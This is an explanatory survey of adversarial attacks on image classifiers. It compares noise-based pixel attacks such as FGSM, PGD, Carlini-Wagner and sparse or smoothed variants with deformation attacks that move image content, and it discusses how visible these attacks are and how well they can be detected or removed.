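# Pixel-level and deformation-based adversarial image attacks: visibility, strength and noise removal

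## Two ways to alter a picture

An adversarial attack alters an image so that a computer program misidentifies it, although a person would still identify it correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In its taxonomy of these attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples in spam filtering back to 2004. It dates the image version to 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

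Most attacks on images slightly raise or lower the picture's brightness values, which leaves a pattern that looks like noise. Others leave the colours nearly unchanged and move the content by small distances, as if the picture were on a rubber sheet being stretched. A visibly noisy attack may be easier to detect in one sense of the word "detect" but not in another.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

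A grey digital image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Research in this field often uses three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, grey), CIFAR-10 (colour thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories such as frogs and trucks) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528.

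A classifier maps such a list to a set of scores, one per category. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes raw scores called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities. The label is the category with the highest number.

The gradient of a score has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient of its "cat" score is (3, −1, 0, 2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01, and brightening the third makes almost no difference. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to find where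 in a photograph an object lies. The score is a complicated function of the image, but near any particular image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its slope. The largest entries therefore mark the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, which an attacker can use to choose which pixels to change and whether to brighten or darken them.

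### What counts as an adversarial example

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example, in which the altered image gets a different label from the original but is "visually similar" to it. They concede that nobody has precisely defined visual similarity, since that would require a formal account of human perception. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, drops similarity and asks only that the true label stay the same while the model's answer becomes wrong. Borji's definition is the useful one here because requiring invisibility would exclude visibly noisy attacks by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

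Both versions also need the model to have classified the unaltered image correctly, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states. Otherwise, a mistake the model already made could count as a successful attack.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make the model give a wrong label that the attacker chose, such as "goldfish" for a photograph of a bicycle. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that untargeted attacks are usually easier because the attacker only has to lower the model's confidence in the right label, without raising its confidence in a chosen wrong one.

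Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the scores or labels that come back. A black-box attacker may also build the image against a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it fools the target model too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews attacks of this type. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST says white-box attacks are studied because they test a system against the worst case.

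The attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the percentage of all test images that the model still labels correctly under attack, so it also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-101, that labels 76.97% of test images correctly. Their attack, which moves image content, succeeded on 99.78% of the correctly labelled images, leaving a robust accuracy of about 0.2%.

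Any such figure depends on the attack used, since a better attack might have made the model misclassify more images. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models by robust accuracy, therefore treats its figures as upper bounds. It also cautions that a good rank does not guarantee safety in use, because the kinds of alteration it tests may not represent all realistic threats.

The best-known way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it practical by finding a fast way to produce the attacked images. Adversarial training cut their digit classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. With harder images, however, it usually lowers accuracy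 on unaltered pictures, according to NIST. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap but it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories.

### Measuring the size of a change

Since "visually similar" has no formula, most researchers put a limit on the size of the change instead. They write the altered image as y = x + r, where x is the original and r is the list of amounts added to its pixels, and they measure r with an Lp norm:

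$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_i |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The three members of this family that matter are L2, L-infinity and L0. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the limit of the formula as p goes to infinity, and it equals the largest single change. The formula does not give L0 directly; by convention, it is the number of pixels that changed. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, while other researchers count each value separately.

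A row of four grey pixels with the values (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), a tiny piece of a striped pattern, shows how the three behave.

| What happens to the row | Result | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every pixel | (0.12, 0.88, 0.12, 0.92) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| One pixel much brighter | (0.6, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole row moves one pixel to the left | (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

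By L0 the faint noise is a bigger change than the single bright pixel. By the other two norms it is far smaller.

An attack's budget, usually written epsilon, is the largest change it may make. With an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which Alaifari and colleagues list as common for ImageNet, every pixel may change by up to two of its 256 levels. The usual budgets for MNIST are much larger, from 0.1 to 0.3, but its pixels are almost all either black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people read the digits without difficulty under perturbations of about that size. In papers on CIFAR-10, a budget of "8" normally means 8/255.

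Two pictures can look different even when the norm of the difference between them is small. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) altered about 4% of the pixels in images of digits to mislead both people and programs. This change is small by L0 and comparable to those in earlier attacks, but people then named the digit correctly only 3% of the time.

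### Changing values and changing positions

The last line of the table differs in kind from the other two. Nobody added anything to the row; its content moved. The natural way to write that is

$$y(u) = x(u + t(u))$$

where u is a position in the new image and t(u) is a displacement. To fill in position u, go to the old image, step away from u by t(u), and copy the value found there. If t(u) is one pixel to the right everywhere, the whole picture moves one pixel to the left. If t(u) varies smoothly from place to place, the picture bends, and the full list of displacements is then a flow field.

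Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, connect the two formulas to an old distinction in computer graphics. How an object looks in a picture depends on its lighting and material, which set how bright each point is, and on its geometry, which sets where each point lands. A pixel-level attack, which has the form x + r, changes the brightness and leaves the geometry alone. A deformation attack changes the geometry and keeps the colours, though not perfectly, because a point moved by half a pixel lands between grid points and the program has to blend the neighbouring values.

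The two attacks overlap mathematically because, as Alaifari and colleagues note, one can always subtract the original image from the deformed one and call the difference r. But a pixel-level attacker searches for small changes to thousands of brightness values, while a deformation attacker searches for small displacements. In the simplest deformation attack, which Engstrom and colleagues study, the attacker slides and rotates the whole picture and chooses only three numbers.

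The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. Xiao and colleagues motivate their attack with the example of an image shifted by one pixel, which is far from the original in L2 distance but looks the same to a person. In the four-pixel row, the shift covers a quarter of the width and anyone would see it. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, it covers less than half of one percent. But in both cases, where a dark pixel meets a bright one at a sharp edge, the shift replaces one with the other and changes the value by nearly the full range.

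Sharif and colleagues report figures for two CIFAR-10 images after slight shifts and rotations. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest single change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change in each value to about 0.03. Some of the distance may come from the edges, since the images come from Engstrom and colleagues, who generally filled the space that a rotation leaves empty with black. Even so, the changes are far larger than any usual budget allows.

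Raising the L-infinity budget to 0.87 to allow such a change would also let an attacker repaint most of the image. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that it is better to change what the attacker adjusts, and builds its attacks from several small steps, each with its own limit: added noise, a flow, a shift and a rotation. Lp distance also has defects as a measure of movement. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plotted it for a handwritten digit sliding across its frame and found that equal shifts in opposite directions can produce different L-infinity distances.

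Shifts this small can also change the label a classifier gives. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut 224-pixel crops out of slightly larger ImageNet photographs and moved the crop by one pixel, so that a column of pixels left on one side and a new one came in on the other, as when a camera turns very slightly. When an adversary could pick the worst one-pixel shift, the label changed for 6.55% of images with DINOv2 and 14.63% with open-CLIP, both large vision models trained on huge collections of pictures. Some of these changes may not be errors. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a vision transformer designed to tolerate shifts of a fraction of a pixel was more robust to realistic shifts than several standard ones.

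A deformation's budget should therefore limit how far pixels travel. In the ResNet-101 experiment of Alaifari and colleagues, the pixel that moved furthest travelled 0.56 of a pixel on average in successful attacks. The deformed images had an average L-infinity distance of 0.19 from the originals, about 24 times the customary 2/255. Giving a pixel-level attack and a deformation the "same budget" is therefore meaningless. A fair comparison has to rely on human viewers or a stand-in for them such as LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network.

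### Noticing, flagging and undoing

Someone who says that noise makes an attack easy to detect may mean that a person would notice it. Whether a person would notice depends on whether they see the original alongside, how long they look, and what they have to decide. Noticing matters if somebody is there to act on it. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person in disguise at an airport, whom guards can stop. Borji replies, in effect, that nobody is watching most image classifiers. A system that verifies millions of faces exists so that nobody has to look at them, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. Some evidence from practice supports Borji. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking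 and blurring rather than by optimising perturbations.

Or the speaker may mean that a program, called a detector, would flag the image as tampered with. A detector is judged by the share of successful attacks it catches and the share of normal images it flags by mistake, which is its false-positive rate. A high false-positive rate can make a detector unusable, since even a rate of 1% on a million ordinary photographs means 10,000 false alarms. *VoteAlign* (2026) counts detections only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and no pixel in them changes by more than 3/255. Few people would expect to see a change that small, so a detector for it has to rely on something other than visible changes. The attacks in that test target only the classifier, whereas an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would also try to evade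 the detector.

The remaining possibility is that a filter, such as a slight blur, would undo the attack, so that the classifier gives the right label again. A filter can run on every incoming image and restore some labels without detecting an attack, so the operator may never learn that one took place. A detector can flag an attack without identifying what the picture showed. Xiao and colleagues used separate experiments to test whether people could notice an attack and whether a filter could undo it. They asked people which of two pictures looked more realistic, then blurred images altered by the same attack and counted how many correct labels returned, and success in one experiment does not imply success in the other.

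## How pixel-level attacks produce noise

A pixel-level attack can leave a faint grain over the whole picture or a few bright specks, depending on how the attacker chooses the changes.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker leaves the model alone and changes the image so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

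$$y = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, \ell))$$

Here J is the loss, ℓ the correct label and ε the budget. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into 1 and each negative entry into −1. Every pixel value therefore goes up or down by exactly ε, unless its gradient is zero or the step would take it past black or white. If four pixels have the gradient (3, −1, 0, 2) and ε is 0.01, the attacker adds (0.01, −0.01, 0, 0.01), and the loss rises by about 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.06. The second pixel changes as much as the first, although it affects the loss a third as much.

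Such small steps work because there are so many of them. Suppose a model's score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are n values, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that helps, the score shifts by εmn. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a step of 2/255 and an average weight of 0.001, that is

$$150{,}528 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 1.18$$

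Each value contributes less than 0.00001 to a label's logit, but a total shift of 1.18 multiplies that label's odds against any other label by about 3.3. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any single value stays at 2/255.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, the contributions would mostly cancel, with about half raising the score and half lowering it. With weights all of size 0.001, the typical shift would be about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the attack's. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in training. Their digit classifier trained on digits with random noise still got 86.2% of FGSM digits wrong, compared with 17.9% for the one trained on FGSM digits.

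For a linear model, FGSM is the best possible attack within an L-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

The linear explanation is disputed. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines through this space and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that lines in the FGSM direction cross more regions than lines in random directions. The paper takes these results as a refutation of the linear explanation. But Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the attacker's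 chosen label changes almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible, because the logit can change almost linearly across many regions if their slopes are similar, and an attacker needs only the overall trend.

The trend does not continue indefinitely, though. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM gives an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. A budget sixteen times larger helps the attacker very little, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens far from it.

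### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard way to test a defence:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, \ell))\right)$$

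The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly changes every pixel value by a small step α. After each step, the projection Π clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Another clip keeps the values between 0 and 1. A single step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM.

With FGSM, nearly every change is either +ε or −ε. In PGD, the sign of a pixel's gradient can flip between steps, so a pixel may go up three times and down twice, for a total change between −ε and +ε. The resulting grain still covers the whole image, and no value changes by more than ε. A variant for L2 budgets divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so pixels with larger gradients change more.

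Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off at nearly the same value every time, but the resulting noise patterns were about as far apart as random points within the budget. A single image therefore has many unrelated noise patterns that work about equally well. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

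### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

FGSM and PGD take a budget and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner turned this around and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their L2 attack solves

$$\min_w \; \|y - x\|_2^2 + c \, f(y), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

$$f(y) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(y)_i - Z(y)_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

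The first term is the squared distance from the original. In the second, Z(y) stands for the logits, and f measures how far the chosen label's logit is below the largest other logit. When κ is zero, f stops falling once the two logits are equal. A larger κ makes the attacker continue until the model predicts the wrong label with high confidence.

The tanh function's output stays between −1 and 1, so rescaling it keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. With simple clipping, a value the optimiser pushed beyond white would have a gradient of zero, so the optimiser would get no signal to bring it back.

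If the constant c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the optimiser moves too quickly towards the wrong label and makes unnecessary changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search for the best c, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They also compared seven versions of f, and the best gave about a third of the distortion of the worst. Versions based on the final probabilities did badly because their gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and then grows enormously, so no single c works throughout the optimisation.

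Carlini and Wagner's attack always made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, choose a randomly selected wrong label, with an average L2 distance of 0.96. If the change were spread evenly over the classifier's 268,203 input numbers, each would move by about half a brightness level. Image files store only whole levels, so Carlini and Wagner rounded the values and, where rounding made the attack fail, repaired it by changing one value at a time. The noise is a very faint grain, stronger in some places than in others.

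Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack penalised every pixel change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes were below it. Penalising only the largest change would affect one pixel at a time, so the optimiser would shrink that change, let another grow, and go back and forth. When any wrong label counted as success, the largest change on ImageNet averaged 0.004, or one brightness level.

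### A few specks: sparse attacks

A sparse attack minimises L0, the number of changed pixels, and lets each of them change as much as necessary:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_0 \quad \text{such that } x + r \text{ gets label } t \text{ and stays within } [0, 1]$$

A count has no useful gradient, since a pixel has either changed or it has not, so the attacker has to choose pixels by some other rule. An early method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), adds them two at a time. For each pair of pixels p and q, the attacker computes

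$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For each pair of pixels, α is how much brightening both pixels raises the score of the chosen label, and β is how much it raises the combined score of all the other labels. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, the attacker picks the one with the largest −αβ, changes both pixels, and repeats the process. This is infeasible on ImageNet because each step would have to consider about 2³⁶ pairs.

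Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel available to their L2 attack. After each successful run, they multiplied each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much it had helped, then froze the least helpful pixel at its original value. They stopped when the attack failed. For random wrong labels, their method changed an average of 16 pixels in an MNIST digit and 13 in a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 56 and 58 for one version of JSMA. On ImageNet it changed 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, or 48 when any wrong label was acceptable.

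The linear example shows why these pixels tend to stand out. Changing 410 colour pixels alters at most 1,230 values. With weights of 0.001, the attacker would have to move all of them from one end of the scale to the other to shift the score by 1.23, about what the faint grain achieved with steps of 2/255. Real attackers do better by picking the pixels with the largest weights, but each pixel still has to shift the score far more than in a dense attack, which produces isolated specks that often differ sharply from their surroundings.

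### Why the pattern is rough

These formulas don't favour smooth changes, because an Lp norm ignores where the changes are. Shuffling them around the picture would leave the norm the same, so smooth shading and harsh speckle can have equal norms. The gradient determines which of them an attack produces, and it usually varies a lot from one pixel to the next. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, describe the gradients of deep networks as having a high-frequency structure. The attacker follows each entry of the gradient separately, so neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions.

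The sign function makes this worse. Two neighbouring pixels with gradients of 0.0001 and −0.0001 have almost the same, negligible influence, yet FGSM moves one up by ε and the other down by ε. Even a smooth gradient can produce an edge. For example, the gradient values (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3) across a row of pixels decrease evenly, but their signs (1, 1, −1, −1) drop abruptly in the middle.

### How much of the noise is high-frequency?

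Roughness can be described precisely by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A sky that gradually darkens has a low frequency, and a pattern that alternates between black and white at every pixel has the highest possible frequency. The Fourier transform and the related discrete cosine transform (DCT) represent any image or noise pattern as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Most of the content in natural photographs is at low frequencies.

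A common view is that adversarial noise is mostly high-frequency. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that attackers with and without access to the model mainly focus on high-frequency components. It attributes this to ordinary models relying on fine detail that is easy to disturb. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) supports this, reporting that high-frequency attacks succeeded with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones.

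Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequencies of this noise in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the originals from the images that fooled the model, and averaged the frequency spectra of the differences. On a normally trained model, the noise was spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is high-frequency only compared with photographs, which have little high-frequency content. On an adversarially trained model, the noise was mostly low-frequency and resembled natural images. They also added single wave patterns to ImageNet pictures without any optimisation, and some of these patterns brought accuracy below 10% at the large L2 size of 24. The normally trained model was sensitive to waves of every frequency except the very lowest.

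Which frequencies matter most also depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) computed which frequencies in the perturbation most influenced the model's output during PGD attacks. For normally trained CIFAR-10 models, these were the higher frequencies. For ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, they were low to middle frequencies, even without adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues argue that the view of adversarial noise as high-frequency came from experiments centred on CIFAR-10.

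Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They trained models on images after randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Models for larger photographs seem to depend more on broad structure, so an attacker has more to disturb at low frequencies.

The results partly conflict. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and that the noise still does damage after either range is filtered out. It concludes that the frequencies involved depend on both the model and the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) treats the relationship between adversarial examples and frequency as unresolved. Some of the disagreement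 is over terminology, since noise spread evenly over all frequencies can count as high-frequency or not depending on the comparison. But adversarial noise is not confined to fine detail, so a filter that removes fine detail cannot be relied on to remove the attack.

### Attacks that smooth their noise

An attacker can also choose the frequencies. The simplest way is to delete the unwanted ones from the gradient before each step. In the version by Maiya and colleagues, the L2 step is proportional to

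$$D^{-1}\left(D(\nabla_x J) \odot M\right)$$

D is the DCT, and M is a mask with ones at the permitted frequencies and zeros elsewhere. The attacker transforms the gradient into frequencies, multiplies by the mask and transforms back. With an L-infinity budget, taking the sign afterwards creates new edges and puts some high frequencies back. Maiya and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues with the first attack aimed at low frequencies, and report that Sharma and colleagues later had high success rates with such attacks against adversarially trained models.

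A low-frequency mask treats every picture alike. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, instead fitted the noise to the picture, so that it is smooth in a clear sky but may be rough in grass and may jump at the outline of an object. They used Laplacian smoothing, which links neighbouring pixels and gives each link a weight w that is large when the two have similar colours. Given rough noise z, the smoothed noise r is the one that minimises

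$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \|\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j\|^2 + (1 - \alpha)\|r - z\|^2$$

The hats mark a rescaling by each pixel's total link weight. The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels, the second keeps r close to z, and α, here a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues built this into two attacks. In PGD they smoothed the gradient before each step. In the Carlini and Wagner attack they made the smoothing part of the function being optimised, so the optimiser could take its effect into account. These are their results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3:

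| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 version | 100% | 1.80 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 4.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that smoothing reduced the distortion of the Carlini and Wagner attack, since an extra restriction should make an attacker's task harder. A weak baseline is the more likely explanation. The unsmoothed attack is designed to find the smallest change, yet it did much worse than PGD here, and Carlini and Wagner reported an average distortion of only 0.32 for untargeted attacks on Inception v3. The test images differed, but a fifteenfold gap suggests that the unsmoothed attack was far from its best. The comparison shows that noise fitted to the picture can fool the model almost every time, but not that it can do so without extra distortion.

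Pictures with large flat areas are harder to attack with smooth noise because they leave it few ways to vary. On one striped image, smoothed PGD needed an L2 distance of 31.76, compared with 2.77 for ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, adversarial training also weakened the smoothed attacks more than the ordinary ones. Against an Inception v3 trained on FGSM-like images, the smoothed Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary version.

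Dabouei and colleagues went for smoothness regardless of the picture's content. They measure the roughness of noise r by blurring it and seeing how much is lost:

$$\Omega(r) = \|r - r * h\|_2^2$$

Here h is a slight Gaussian blur and the asterisk stands for applying it. Their attack, SmoothFool, first uses an older method called DeepFool to find a nearby image x_p on the border between two labels. It treats the border there as flat, with w as the direction straight across it. Moving along w would be the shortest way over, but w is rough, so SmoothFool blurs it into a smoother direction w̃ and goes further:

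$$r = \frac{w^\top (x_p - x)}{w^\top \tilde{w}} \, \tilde{w}$$

The fraction is the length needed to reach the border in the new direction. Because the real border is curved, the attacker repeats the procedure until the label changes. Clipping each pixel separately to the range 0 to 1 would create new edges in the noise, so SmoothFool spreads each correction over the surrounding area.

Against VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, the part of the noise that a slight blur removed made up 87% of the noise's total squared size for DeepFool and 5% for SmoothFool. Both attacks fooled the model more than 99.9% of the time, but SmoothFool's noise was larger, with an average L2 size of 0.58 compared with 0.25 for DeepFool. The SmoothFool paper puts the general increase at 1.8 times, but its CIFAR-10 figures show roughly eight times, from about 0.2 to 1.6.

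SmoothFool also works with much stronger smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it still fooled the models on half the images when the blur's standard deviation was about 33 pixels, slightly more than the width of the picture. Noise this smooth is close to a constant added to each colour channel, which tints the whole image. Some categories were much more vulnerable than others. With a standard deviation of 100 pixels, the attack fooled one CIFAR-10 model on 52% of birds but only 6.5% of automobiles.

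### Choosing the norm

An attacker can also change the texture of the noise without any smoothing step, by choosing a different p in the Lp norm. For a linear score with gradient g, the most damaging change within an Lp budget, for p above 1, is proportional to

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

This follows from ordinary constrained maximisation if one ignores the limits at black and white. For the gradient (3, −1, 0, 2), scaled so that the largest change is 1, it gives:

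| p | Exponent | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| infinity | 0 | 1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, −0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1, −0.11, 0, 0.44 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1, −0.01, 0, 0.20 |
| approaching 1 | approaching infinity | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The first row is FGSM. As p falls towards 1, the attacker puts more and more of the change into the most influential pixels.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) examine how this works out on real networks. They attacked nine models on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers, and German traffic signs. Five of the models were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patches, and four were vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole picture. Each model had a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The values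 of p ran from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, plus 1.01. For each combination, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, which made the attacks equally effective at every p.

They measured sparsity in two ways, by the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, and by the Hoyer measure:

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \|r\|_1 / \|r\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

N is the number of pixel values. The Hoyer measure is 0 when all the changes have the same size and 1 when only one value changes. Unlike L0, neither measure gives much weight to tiny changes. To measure smoothness, Duhme and colleagues checked how much a Gaussian blur and a low-pass filter each changed the noise, and how well the slope around each pixel's neighbours predicted that pixel.

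Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity mostly fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but had a peak near 1.3. Duhme and colleagues then looked for the p that made the worst of the five scores as good as possible, which was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for the transformers varied more and were often 1.4 to 1.5. After adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image, so training against noise seems especially effective against sparse attacks.

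The peak in sparsity is odd, since the linear formula predicts that noise should only get sparser as p approaches 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute it mainly to a change of algorithm. They used Auto-Frank-Wolfe at every value except exactly p = 1, where they used a different algorithm. By their count of changed pixels, the algorithm used at p = 1 gave less sparse noise for most models, though one passage of the paper mistakenly states the reverse. But switching algorithms between 1 and 1.01 can explain only a drop in sparsity at 1, and hardly a peak at 1.3.

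A more serious weakness of the smoothness results is that the scores, as Duhme and colleagues define them, depend on the strength of the noise as well as its texture. Doubling every change doubles the measured roughness. Equally effective attacks at different p can differ in strength, so part of the gain in smoothness may come from fainter noise. Dabouei and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own measure and added a version divided by the noise's total energy. The range from 1.3 to 1.5 is therefore best read as a compromise between these scores, which Duhme and colleagues did not check against the judgments of human viewers.

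## How deformation attacks move image content

When an attacker moves an image's content, the change in each pixel's brightness depends on what the picture contains nearby.

### What a small displacement changes

A row of grey pixels might have the values (50, 80, 110, 140, 140, 140) on a scale from 0 to 255. The left part gets brighter by 30 levels per pixel, and the right part is flat. If every pixel in the new row takes its value from half a pixel to its right, the first pixel becomes 65, halfway between 50 and 80, and the next two also rise by 15. The flat pixels stay at 140.

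For a small displacement t(u), the general rule is

$$y(u) - x(u) \approx \nabla x(u) \cdot t(u)$$

where ∇x(u) is the slope of the picture at position u, in grey levels per pixel, horizontally and vertically. Only movement across an edge counts. If brightness rises by 30 levels per pixel from left to right and is constant from top to bottom, a displacement of 0.2 pixels to the right and 2 pixels down changes the value by 6, all of it from the sideways part. The approximation fails where the slope changes within the distance moved, as it does in fine texture.

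An attacker who can only move content cannot alter an evenly lit, cloudless sky, although a pixel-level attacker could easily add grain to it. The effect of a displacement on the classifier's score is the product of how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter and how sharply brightness changes around it. Where brightness is uniform, this product is zero, however sensitive the classifier is to those pixels. Any optimiser that follows the gradient of the score will therefore concentrate the displacements on edges.

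Xiao and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. When their attack made a classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 2, the displacements clustered along the digit's outline, sometimes pointing in different directions. In a photograph of a mountain bike and other objects, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, whether the target label was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat. They took the clustering as a sign that edges are important to classification. They may be right, but the clustering is weak evidence, because the slope factor would concentrate the flow at edges even if the classifier were equally sensitive everywhere.

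### Blending neighbouring pixels

When a displacement ends between grid points, the program usually blends values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the sampling point lies a fraction a of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and a fraction b of the way from the top pair to the bottom pair, the new value is

$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{00} + a(1-b)\,x_{10} + (1-a)b\,x_{01} + ab\,x_{11}$$

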